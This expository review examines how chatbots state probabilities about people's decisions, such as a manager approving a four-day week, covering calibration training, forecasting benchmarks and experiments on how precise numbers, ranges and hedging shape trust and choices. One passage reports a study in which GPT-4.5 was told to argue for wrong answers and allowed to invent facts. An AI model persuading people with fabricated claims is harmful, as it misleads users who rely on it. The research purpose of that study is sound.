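Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before training with rewards. They had the model answer each question 50 times and set a target confidence for each response, halfway between the overall success rate and that response's own result. If 35 of the 50 answers (70%) are right, the right ones get a target of 85% and the wrong ones 35%, so the average target is still 70%. They then trained the model on an equal number of examples for each target value, so that it learned to write low and middling numbers. The added stage improved calibration and discrimination for five reward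 methods.

A developer could reward forecasts about managers in the same way, by setting *z* to 1 if the manager agreed and using only the Brier part, −(c − z)². The preliminary stage would be harder to copy, because answering a mathematics problem 50 times shows how often the model succeeds, but 50 forecasts about one manager would all be checked against the same outcome. The developer would have to derive the targets from many comparable managers, which brings back the reference class problem.

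Other methods don't need outcomes. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to each question, measured how much they agreed, and trained models to add a matching phrase. If 15 of 20 answers were the same, the phrase would be "quite likely". On a scale where 0.5 means the phrases are unrelated to the agreement between answers and 1 means they match it perfectly, three models' scores rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. The training makes a model's wording reflect how much its answers vary, but a model that wrongly predicts a yes for this manager in all 20 runs will learn to call that prediction "certain".

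Changing how the question is asked can make extreme probabilities less common. *Hearsay or Fact?* compared asking for one probability with asking for five candidate probabilities and a weight for each. In all 15 setups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the weighted answers were less often at the extreme ends of the scale. The everyday scenarios had no true outcomes, so it is unknown whether the weighted answers were more accurate.

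### Forecasts of public events

When models forecast elections, prices and wars, people do check the results, and the results are now very good.

The main benchmark is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, a Brier score of 0.117, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A year later, the best model scored 0.102, still 0.017 worse than the superforecasters. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them.

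Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so it compares improving systems with an old result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because its professional forecasters take part every season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 the margin was about 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

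Most of the leading systems are specialised. They search for news, break questions into parts and combine several models' forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general chatbots about six months behind them and expects them to match the best human forecasters by the end of 2026.

This success doesn't settle whether a chatbot can be trusted with a question about a manager, because developers get feedback on forecasts of public events but not on forecasts about managers. A system entered in ForecastBench gets preliminary scores after about ten days, based on at least 225 questions, and a place on the main leaderboard after 50 days. Its developers can see what went wrong, change the system and try again.

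Part of ForecastBench uses questions from prediction markets and similar sites and shows forecasters the current market price, so on these questions the systems also start from a human forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, 2026 had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. A system could do well on these questions by staying close to the price, which already reflects what thousands of people think. There is no market price to follow on a question such as whether a particular manager will agree to a four-day week.

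The user's question is also conditional, since she wants to know what he will say if she asks. Alexander reports that in a test about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best human forecasters.

Even a good answer to an "if" question can mislead. If 80% of employees who ask for a four-day week get it, partly because many ask only after a hint from their manager, the chance for someone who asks without a hint could be much lower. Alexander describes the same problem with forecasts about elections and the economy, where a bad economy may affect who wins.

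### The test that is missing

There seems to be no published study in which people asked a chatbot for the percentage chance that someone they know would do something, and researchers then recorded what that person did. Schwager and colleagues describe a similar gap. Studies of calibration mostly use questions with a right answer, while studies of simulating people mostly check whether the predicted action was right and ignore the probability.

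The test proposed earlier, in which employees describe their managers to a model before asking for a change in their hours, would fill this gap. It could also cover other requests, such as asking a friend for a loan, as long as the participants had already decided to ask. The model would give its percentage in several separate chats and estimate the base rate separately. Comparing both with the outcomes would show whether adjusting for the individual made the forecasts better or worse.

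Participants shouldn't see the percentage until they have their answer. Otherwise, it could affect whether they ask, and the record would be misleading even if the forecasts were perfect. Suppose 100 people each get a forecast of 30%, and 30 of them would hear a yes if they all asked. If the 40 least hopeful people see the number and give up, and all of them would have been refused, the other 60 get 30 yeses. Their success rate is 50%, so an accurate forecast looks 20 points too low.

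A study of this kind could start with about 200 requests. The margin of error on the overall share of yeses would be about seven points, so a gap as large as the untuned 8B model's 20 points would be obvious. Checking whether people say yes 73% of the time when the model states "73%" would take far more requests, as would comparing forecasts about bosses with forecasts about friends.

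## How readers take exact numbers, ranges and words

A user who asks how her manager will behave and reads "73%" can't see how the model's earlier forecasts turned out. She has to use the form of the answer to judge how much the model knows about her manager. People often judge each other's numbers the same way.

### Why 73 sounds better informed than 70

*Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) mentions an expedition that measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002 so that nobody would think it had rounded the figure.

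The philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences of this kind in 1975 by suggesting that listeners assume speakers are cooperative, which includes saying only what they have grounds for and giving no more detail than is useful. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, apply this to numbers. Nobody minds if a friend driving over from another city says she'll arrive in two hours and takes two and a half, but if she says "115 minutes" and is half an hour late, people start to wonder what has happened to her.

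Someone who hears "73%" from a colleague can assume the colleague had a reason for not rounding to 70%.

This inference is often sensible when the estimate comes from a person. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people tended to use more significant figures when they were more confident and more accurate. The number of figures added information beyond the confidence ratings people gave. Nobody has shown the same for chatbots, whose percentages can differ by more than three points between two runs on the same description.

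Experiments show that exact numbers make people expect smaller errors, although few people take "73%" literally, as meaning between 72.5% and 73.5%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a margin that small would require about 30,000 comparable managers.

### Times, prices and distances

Zhang and Schwarz told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks". The students then circled the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar.

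| Announced duration | Average time between earliest and latest dates |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 140 days |
| 12 months | 105 days |
| 52 weeks | 84 days |

The students treated the same estimate as much more precise when it was given in weeks. If percentages worked the same way, someone who thought "about 70%" could be off by 15 points might think "73%" could be off by only nine.

In another of their studies, people expected a navigation device to last 89 minutes when its battery life was described as "up to 2 hours", and 106 minutes when it was described as "up to 120 minutes".

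An exact number also affects what people think of whoever gives it. In the first of two experiments that Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2014, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions and judged how confident those people were. The volunteers thought people who gave more exact answers were more confident. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives the example of "2,611 miles" against "2,600 miles".

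In one experiment, 163 players guessed the prices of goods, with suggestions from an audience. Some suggestions were round, such as $60, and others more exact, such as $63. When the players chose advisers for later rounds, they preferred audience members who had given exact figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* notes that exact figures affect how confident someone seems, and that a charlatan could use false precision to seem like an expert.

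In a preregistered study of 195 people, *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Schultze and Loschelder (2020) found no backlash against extremely precise advice. Making advice more precise either increased people's reliance on it or made no difference. People also judged precise advice to be better, which statistically accounted for their greater reliance on it, but the study did not manipulate perceived quality and so can't prove that it was the cause.

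### When readers doubt the source

If precision impresses readers because it suggests that the speaker is knowledgeable, it should stop impressing them once they think the speaker knows little. Zhang and Schwarz tested this with a news article saying that a car company would release a new model in "2 years" or, for other participants, "104 weeks". Participants read that the date came from either the company's chief research officer or a rumour on a fan website, and estimated how long any delay would be.

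| Source | Expected delay after "2 years" | Expected delay after "104 weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| Chief research officer | 17.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Rumour on a fan website | 17.4 months | 13.8 months |

The difference was statistically significant only for the research officer. Honesty mattered too. When a power company with a good reputation promised to end a blackout "within 96 hours", people gave a 17% chance that it would finish more than a day early. When it promised "within 4 days", they gave 43%. For a company that had repeatedly falsified its financial records, the wording made no clear difference. (These were small studies, with 128 and 65 participants, so precision may have had some effect that they were unable to detect.)

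A chatbot's only information about the user's manager is what the user has typed, so in this respect it is closer to the fan website. It is unclear whether users see it that way.

In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) found that a price's precision affected people's estimates when the price came from a retailer, but not when a computer program had supposedly calculated it. They told 112 people that a DVD drive retailed for either $30 or $29.75, and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed a cost $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the exact one. When it came from the program, they guessed $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the exact one, which is not a meaningful difference.

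More recent work on AI found the opposite. In *When do you trust AI?*, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) ran five studies and found that consumers gave better evaluations and were more willing to act on information from an AI when it was more precise. In three of the studies, they found statistical evidence that greater trust explained the effect.

The results may be compatible. The program in the earlier study averaged the prices at three shops, and an average can come out at $29.75 without anyone choosing to be exact. A chatbot that writes "I'd put it at 73%" seems to have picked the number, much as a person would. This explanation is only a guess, since the two papers differ in other ways, but it suggests that the later result is the better guide to chatbots.

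Kim and colleagues also found that the effect of precision depended on how accurate the AI's information was and how good the recommended products were. Shoppers can often check both, but the user can't check a forecast about her manager until he answers, so there may be little to correct her first impression before then.

The fan-website result suggests that a chatbot's exact figure might impress readers less if the chatbot also said, "I know nothing about him except what you've told me", but someone would have to test this.

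### From quantities to probabilities

These experiments used times, prices and distances. An exact figure for one of these suggests that the true value is close by, so "96 hours" makes people expect the power back after about that long. A probability for one event is different, because the manager will say yes or no, and neither answer is close to 73%. An exact probability can properly suggest, at most, that the estimate has good evidence behind it, not that the manager is predictable.

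The closest of these experiments to a percentage forecast used basketball statistics. In their 2013 paper, Zhang and Schwarz told students that LeBron James, fifth in a ranking of players by shooting percentage, had made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The students then guessed the percentage for the player ranked eighth. The average guess was 41.0% among students told 50% and 47.3% among those told 50.2%. The extra digit had no clear effect on other students' guesses for the player ranked 108th, presumably because a fifth of a percentage point seemed irrelevant when estimating the percentage of a player so far down the list.

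An extra digit in a percentage can keep people's own estimates closer to it. But 50.2% described shots that James had already taken, so the exact figure was justified. These experiments don't directly show how much more a user trusts "73%" than "70%" as the chance that one person will agree.

The setting probably also matters. In two experiments, *Context, precision, and social perception* found that people form different impressions of speakers who say "forty-nine minutes" and speakers who say "around fifty minutes", and that these impressions depend heavily on context. A user who wants a rough idea of her chances may react differently to an exact figure than an investor would.

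### What it is 73% of

Readers can also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. In 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues published a survey of people in five cities about the meaning of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". The standard meaning is that it rains on three in ten days with such a forecast. New York was the only city where most people chose this meaning. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most popular answer was that it would rain 30% of the time, and the second most popular was that it would rain in 30% of the area.

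Readers can misunderstand "73% likely to agree" in similar ways. The user might think that her manager is 73% in favour of the idea, or that he will grant most of what she asks for. The chatbot could prevent this by writing "if 100 people asked managers like yours, I'd expect about 73 to get a yes". But that sounds as though someone had counted, so "about 70" would be better there too for an untested forecast.

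Some readers treat a high probability as advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 601 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said only that a large rise was "likely" or "unlikely", or that there was "about a 75% chance" or "about a 25% chance" of one. Participants rated how clearly the forecast implied that they should or shouldn't invest. "About a 75% chance" implied a recommendation about as clearly as "likely" did.

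Participants then read that they had acted on the forecast and had gained or lost as a result. They mostly judged the adviser by whether the implied recommendation had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel allowed for this, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome was almost unrelated to how credible people thought the adviser was, and it didn't predict how accurate they thought the forecast was.

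Judging a chatbot's forecast by a single outcome would be harsh. Even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about 27 of every 100 users who read that someone is 73% likely to agree to a request will be refused, and those who took the number to mean "go ahead" will think the forecast was wrong.

Collins and Mandel recommend separating forecasts from advice, with numbers for the forecast and reasoned arguments for the advice. A chatbot could say the chance is about 70%, then discuss separately whether a refusal would do enough harm to make asking a bad idea.

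### Whether ranges cost trust

According to the third view, the model should show how uncertain its estimate is. A developer might worry that users will stop trusting a chatbot that answers "between 55% and 85%".

Experiments on official statistics suggest they won't. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people. Some participants also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", while others read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

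The table shows how far each addition moved the average rating, in standard deviations, compared with giving the estimate alone. The table combines the three topics because their results were similar.

| Addition | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | +0.45 | −0.17 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Vague caveat | +1.17 | −0.75 | −0.28 |

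People noticed the uncertainty in both cases, but only the vague caveat clearly reduced trust. In a second experiment, the caveat again reduced trust in the number, though not in the source.

People might react differently to a forecast than to a fact about the present, such as the unemployment rate. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both. They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" reduced trust in the number slightly, if at all, and didn't affect trust in the source. The effect was similarly small in a second study of 2,309 people, which included predictions of deaths. Vague statements of uncertainty could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

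The findings are mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range said they trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number did.

Experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, which Collins and Mandel set out to replicate, provide some evidence on probabilities of single events. Forecasters gave the chance of an event as "20%", "10%–30%" or "unlikely". People found the three kinds of forecast about equally credible before they knew the outcome. If the event then happened, forecasters who had given an exact number or a range kept more of their credibility than those who had written "unlikely".

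Adding a range therefore seems to reduce readers' trust only slightly. That suits a statistics office whose figures are reliable. But some loss of trust would be appropriate for a chatbot's untested forecast about a manager, so a range that barely reduces trust may not be enough of a warning.

Readers may also not realize that a wider range means more uncertainty. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range for unemployment, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was didn't clearly change. They may not have known whether 71,000 people either way was a lot. A range of percentages should be easier to judge, since readers know the scale runs from 0 to 100, but the result is still a reason to explain briefly why a range is wide.

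People also like narrow ranges. Yaniv and Foster (1995), whose study Zhang and Schwarz describe, offered people two estimates of an amount that was $22.5 billion. Eighty percent preferred "$18–$20 billion", which misses the amount, to "$20–$40 billion", which contains it. This preference is partly reasonable, because the middle of the narrow range is closer to the true amount ($3.5 billion away, compared with $7.5 billion). But users who can't compare a forecast with the outcome may reward narrowness for its own sake, and a developer who trains a chatbot on their ratings could then teach it to write ranges that are too narrow.

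### "Likely" means different things

The user could avoid percentages by asking for an answer in words, but she would then have to know what those words mean when the model uses them.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the percentages that models and 123 people attached to 17 expressions of probability. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of them. The medians were 15 percentage points apart for "likely", 10 points apart for "probable" and "unlikely", and the same for "almost certain" and "about even". After the study appeared in *npj Complexity*, Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gave the example of a model that writes "likely" for an 80% chance while its reader takes it to mean about 65%.

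The language of the conversation made a difference too. GPT-4's typical value for "we doubt" shifted by 40 points between English and Chinese.

Newer models seem closer to people in how they interpret probability words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what percentage each of 11 probability expressions stands for, and compared the answers with averages pooled from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the right order and matched people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The values of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, so the models rated the two words about five points higher on average.

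The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models took to mean a 51% chance and people a 37% chance. The 37% is an average, as some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

The two studies tested models of different ages and compared them with different groups of people. Tang and colleagues put the expressions into short stories, while Petridis and colleagues presented them alone. The 15-point gap for "likely" may therefore not apply to a current chatbot, but a smaller gap could remain.

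Replacing a number with a word loses some information even when the same model converts the word back. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the model what number that word stood for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. By comparison, rounding a percentage to the nearest ten moves it by only about 2.5 points on average. Human readers add further error because they interpret the same word differently. When Collins and Mandel asked people what "likely" meant, their answers averaged 63%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

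A model can also define a word in the usual way but use it differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numerical meanings that people give to 115 expressions. They then tested whether these meanings could separate right from wrong answers when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 expressed doubt in words. The meanings did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. So even a user who understands "probably" as most people do may misjudge how often a model is right when it uses the word.

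A chatbot can avoid much of this by giving the word and the number together, as in "probably, about 70%".

### What rounding does for the reader

The best evidence that rounding helps readers concerns memory. Nguyen and colleagues showed 1,047 people three news extracts containing six numbers, either in full or rounded to a single leading digit. For example, one group read that a university system had accepted 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants, and the other read 30,000 of 40,000. Everyone then tried to recall the numbers and use them, for instance to estimate the share of applicants accepted. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the one based on the exact figures, even for participants who had seen only the rounded ones.

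| Task | Correct after exact numbers | Correct after round numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the numbers | 49% | 68% |
| Estimating from them | 27% | 60% |

People who had read less precise numbers gave more accurate answers. This probably matters little for a single "73%", which is easy to remember. It could matter if the chatbot compares several plans and gives a 73% chance for asking now, 58% for waiting until the annual review and 81% for proposing a trial. The user may remember 70%, 60% and 80% better. The differences between the exact figures are also no more reliable than the figures.

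For a single forecast, the stronger reason to round is to avoid making the forecast look more precise than it is. A chatbot could write "about 73%" instead of rounding, but that may not be enough. Kerr and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, adding a word such as "around" or "estimated" changed neither how uncertain people thought a figure was nor how much they trusted it. If the same is true of forecasts about people, readers will take "about 73%" to be nearly as exact as "73%", and the chatbot will have to round the number itself.

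## What over-exact forecasts do to decisions

A misleading percentage does harm only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a yes to the four-day week is worth 10 to the user, on any scale she likes, and a refusal would cost her 5 in embarrassment and goodwill. If the chance of a yes is *p*, asking is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

on average, so she should ask whenever the chance is above one third.

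| Chatbot writes | Evidence supports | What she does | Average loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 60% | Asks, as she should | 0 |
| 45% | 25% | Asks, but shouldn't | 1.25 |
| 25% | 45% | Stays silent, but should ask | 1.75 |

The 13-point error in the first row causes her no loss, because both figures are above one third and lead to the same decision. When an error does change her decision, the loss is 15 times the distance between the supported chance and one third. Writing 73% instead of 70% could cause a loss of at most 15 × 0.03 = 0.45, and only if her break-even point were between the two. For a single decision, a spurious last digit does little harm, but a forecast that is 20 points off can cause a large loss.

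The same number was harmless when she was deciding whether to ask, but it can hurt her if she also uses it to plan around a yes. Suppose she could pay now for a Friday course, and would gain 2 overall if her manager agrees and lose 4 if he refuses. She should book only if the chance of a yes is above two thirds. Booking looks worthwhile at 73%, but at 60% she would lose 0.4 on average.

### How far a forecast moves people

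Few people simply adopt a number they are given. Psychologists measure its influence as the weight on advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that someone ignored the advice, and 1 means that they copied it.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured this for predictions about romantic attraction. They gave 286 people a description of a man or a woman and a photograph of a possible date. Participants predicted, on scales from 1 to 100, how attractive and funny the person would find the date and how much they would enjoy dinner together. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice was the average of 48 earlier participants' predictions, and it was the same for everyone who judged the same pair. Some participants read that the numbers came from those people, and others read that they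 came from an algorithm.

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.26 when it was labeled as coming from "people" and 0.38 when it was labeled as coming from an "algorithm". The label had a similar effect when they guessed how much a stranger weighed or forecast the ranking of pop songs. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the result for attraction expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

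A difference of 0.12 in the weight the user gives the forecast could occasionally change her decision. If she puts her chance at 38% and the model then says 25%, a weight of 0.26 brings her estimate to 34.6% and she asks, while a weight of 0.38 brings it to 33.1% and she doesn't. If she had started at 50%, she would need a weight above two thirds to give up. On these figures, one pessimistic forecast mostly stops people who were already close to giving up.

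Relying more on an algorithm can improve accuracy. When participants guessed the stranger's weight, the advice was within a pound of the truth, so those who relied on it more did better. In a later experiment, professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithms less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The user, however, doesn't know how much to rely on a chatbot's forecast about her manager.

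### Assistants that are always wrong

People might learn how much to trust a chatbot by using it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with university students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant.

In the main comparison, the researchers told the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often it persuaded the student.

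| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers became warier of the bad assistant, while those who didn't learn them trusted it about as much as the good one. The 10-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Trust also started high and fell as students saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, participants accepted advice from an AI 83% of the time and from a human adviser 65% of the time.

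The researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, so these percentages are probably higher than an ordinary chatbot would achieve. When the assistant only stated an answer, it changed the minds of 17% of students on questions they had confidently got right, compared with 42% when it argued its case. Chatbots tend to give a figure like "73%" after several sensible-sounding paragraphs about the user's manager, so it may influence her more than the number alone would.

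### Tone and detail

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 participants to rate factual claims and controversial opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI's response, and rate them again. The study varied the wording of the responses, which were hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

Neutral responses moved beliefs towards the AI's position by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. Only neutral responses made people clearly more likely to change sides than hedged ones did. Responses with more sources, facts and statistics also had more influence.

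A calmly worded percentage may be more persuasive than "he'll definitely say yes" because it combines a neutral tone with a statistic. This is an inference, since Wu and colleagues did not test statistics separately from facts and sources, or test any forecast about a person.

The effect of wording also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. On average, they relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time. The same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that readers hardly take it as a sign of doubt.

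Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of people relying on wrong answers by multiplying these reliance rates by how often models' strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong. The result was about 7% (66% × 11%) for GPT-4o in English and about 55% (79% × 70%) for a small Llama model in Japanese. Nobody observed people accepting wrong answers at these rates, because the reliance rates and error rates came from different sets of questions.

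### From quiz answers to managers

Unlike the answer to a quiz question, a manager's answer can't be looked up, so the user has to ask him. People may also trust an AI less on matters that seem subjective. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, responses moved beliefs about factual claims by 15.4 points and opinions by 10.9. People with stronger initial views changed them less, and a user who has worked for her manager for years may well have strong views about him.

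The closest experiment on predictions about behaviour suggests that people are easy to convince. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people played a simulated investment game and then read predictions about their own future investing. The researchers had made up all the predictions but presented them as coming from an AI, from astrology and from a personality test.

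Participants who received favourable predictions mostly found them convincing. In the researchers' statistical model, women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group, rated the validity of the AI's predictions at 5.1 out of 7. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 points lower. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever the source. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's.

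If this pattern extends to predictions about other people, the user may resist a discouraging forecast of 25% more than an encouraging one of 73%. That would partly protect her from the most harmful error in the first table. But Lee and colleagues measured people's beliefs, not their later actions, and someone who already dreads a refusal might readily believe the 25%.

Together, these experiments make it likely that a chatbot's forecast would sway some users near their break-even point. They don't show how many, because none of them followed people deciding whether to approach someone they knew.

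### Warnings in the right place

The third view is that the chatbot should show its doubts. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a puzzle task and found that whether this improves decisions depends on where the doubts appear. An AI had to pick the piece that a human partner described, and the partner could not see its choice. In a separate study, 210 people read records of these exchanges and decided whether to accept each move. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

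| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Its original wording | 79% | 78% |
| Plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Plus the description, and doubt on some moves the researchers knew were wrong | 74% | 36% |
| Plus the description, and doubt when the AI was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

With the original wording, people couldn't tell good moves from bad ones. Expressing doubt about the bad moves helped them a lot, as the third row shows, but that requires already knowing which moves are bad. A real AI has to use its own uncertainty, as in the last row. On these moves, that uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong, so the warnings also put people off many good moves.

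If a chatbot adds "but I'm not certain" to every forecast about a manager, users can't tell its better forecasts from its worse ones. The precise description helped even without a measure of uncertainty, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. The nearest equivalent in a forecast is a stated base rate and adjustment, which the user can correct.

Showing probabilities didn't clearly help people spot an AI's mistakes either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with an AI's answers, 60% of which were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, and people who also saw the AI's probability for each option scored 47.0%. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI every time. A written explanation from the AI raised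 the score to 72.5%.

Each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from probabilities. The success of explanations may not carry over to managers, because a careful reader can check each step of a logical argument, but a manager can't check in the same way whether "he dislikes surprises" makes a refusal more likely.

### When calibrated numbers still mislead

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can lead sensible people to make worse decisions than they could have made. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this for people who combine an AI's confidence with their own.

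The table below divides 400 hypothetical users into four groups of 100 and shows how many of the managers in each group would agree. Half of the users are hopeful about their managers before they consult the chatbot, and half are doubtful.

| | Doubtful users | Hopeful users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says 30% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Chatbot says 45% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| All | 35% | 40% | |

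The chatbot is perfectly calibrated, and the hopeful users are right to be more hopeful. But with a break-even point of one third, they should ask when the forecast is 30% and stay silent when it is 45%, which no reasonable person would do without having seen this table.

This pattern could arise if hopeful users who hear 30% know something encouraging that they didn't tell the chatbot, while some hopeful users who hear 45% have a charming manager who rarely approves anything. The manager's charm raises the user's hopes, and the user's description of that charm raises the chatbot's forecast, so the user counts the same weak evidence twice.

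Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that an AI can avoid the problem if its forecasts are also calibrated separately for people with different levels of confidence. In this example, the chatbot would first ask the user how likely she thinks a yes is, then give the figure for her group (10%, 50%, 60% or 30%).

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later tested the idea in an online card game with 703 participants, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards. An AI then gave its probability that the card was red, and participants could change their guess.

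The AI's probabilities were calibrated in every version of the game, but the researchers varied how well people's confidence fitted with the AI's by controlling which cards people saw. When someone's first guess was the worse bet, they switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the versions with a good fit than in the one with a poor fit. In the poor-fit version, adjusting the AI's numbers to people's confidence raised this rate by only about 2 points. So the fit seems to matter, but it may be hard to repair afterwards.

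*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that people can learn more efficiently how best to use an AI's predictions when its confidence fits perfectly with theirs. But to learn this from experience, they have to see how things turn out.

### Forecasts that nobody tests

If the user hears 25% and decides not to ask her manager, she never finds out that her chance was really 45%. She may even feel grateful to the chatbot for sparing her a refusal. Jones and colleagues list interpersonal matters among those where people may never get feedback. In their study, students who got no feedback kept trusting an assistant that was always wrong.

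Doctors have a similar problem, since they learn whether a treatment works only from patients who receive it. For a chatbot's developer, the missing answers would make excessive pessimism harder to detect than excessive optimism. Suppose the chatbot tells 100 users 73% when the evidence supports 60%, and tells another 100 users 25% when the evidence supports 45%. The first group asks and gets about 60 yeses, so the developer notices that the chatbot is too optimistic. The second group doesn't ask, so the data don't show the 175 units of value those users forgo in total.

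A developer who lowered every forecast by 13 points in response would make things worse, because the second group would now be told 12%. Results from users who ask despite a low forecast wouldn't fully correct this, because the least hopeful people are the most likely to give up.

### Asking as if the answer were no

The user might hear that her manager has a 25% chance of agreeing and still ask, but apologetically, and offer to drop the idea before he or she has replied. This could cause the refusal she expects. The sociologist Robert Merton named this effect a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948.

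In a 1986 experiment by Rebecca Curtis and Kim Miller, students talked with someone they had just met. Beforehand, the researchers led some students to believe that this person liked them and others to believe that the person disliked them, regardless of the truth. Those who thought they were disliked disclosed less about themselves, disagreed more and were less warm, and their partners ended up liking them less.

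Such effects can be much weaker outside the laboratory. In a 2005 review of decades of research on schools, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that teachers' expectations influence pupils' results, but usually not by much. Nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot's forecast changes how people make a request, or whether a change in how they ask affects the answer they get.

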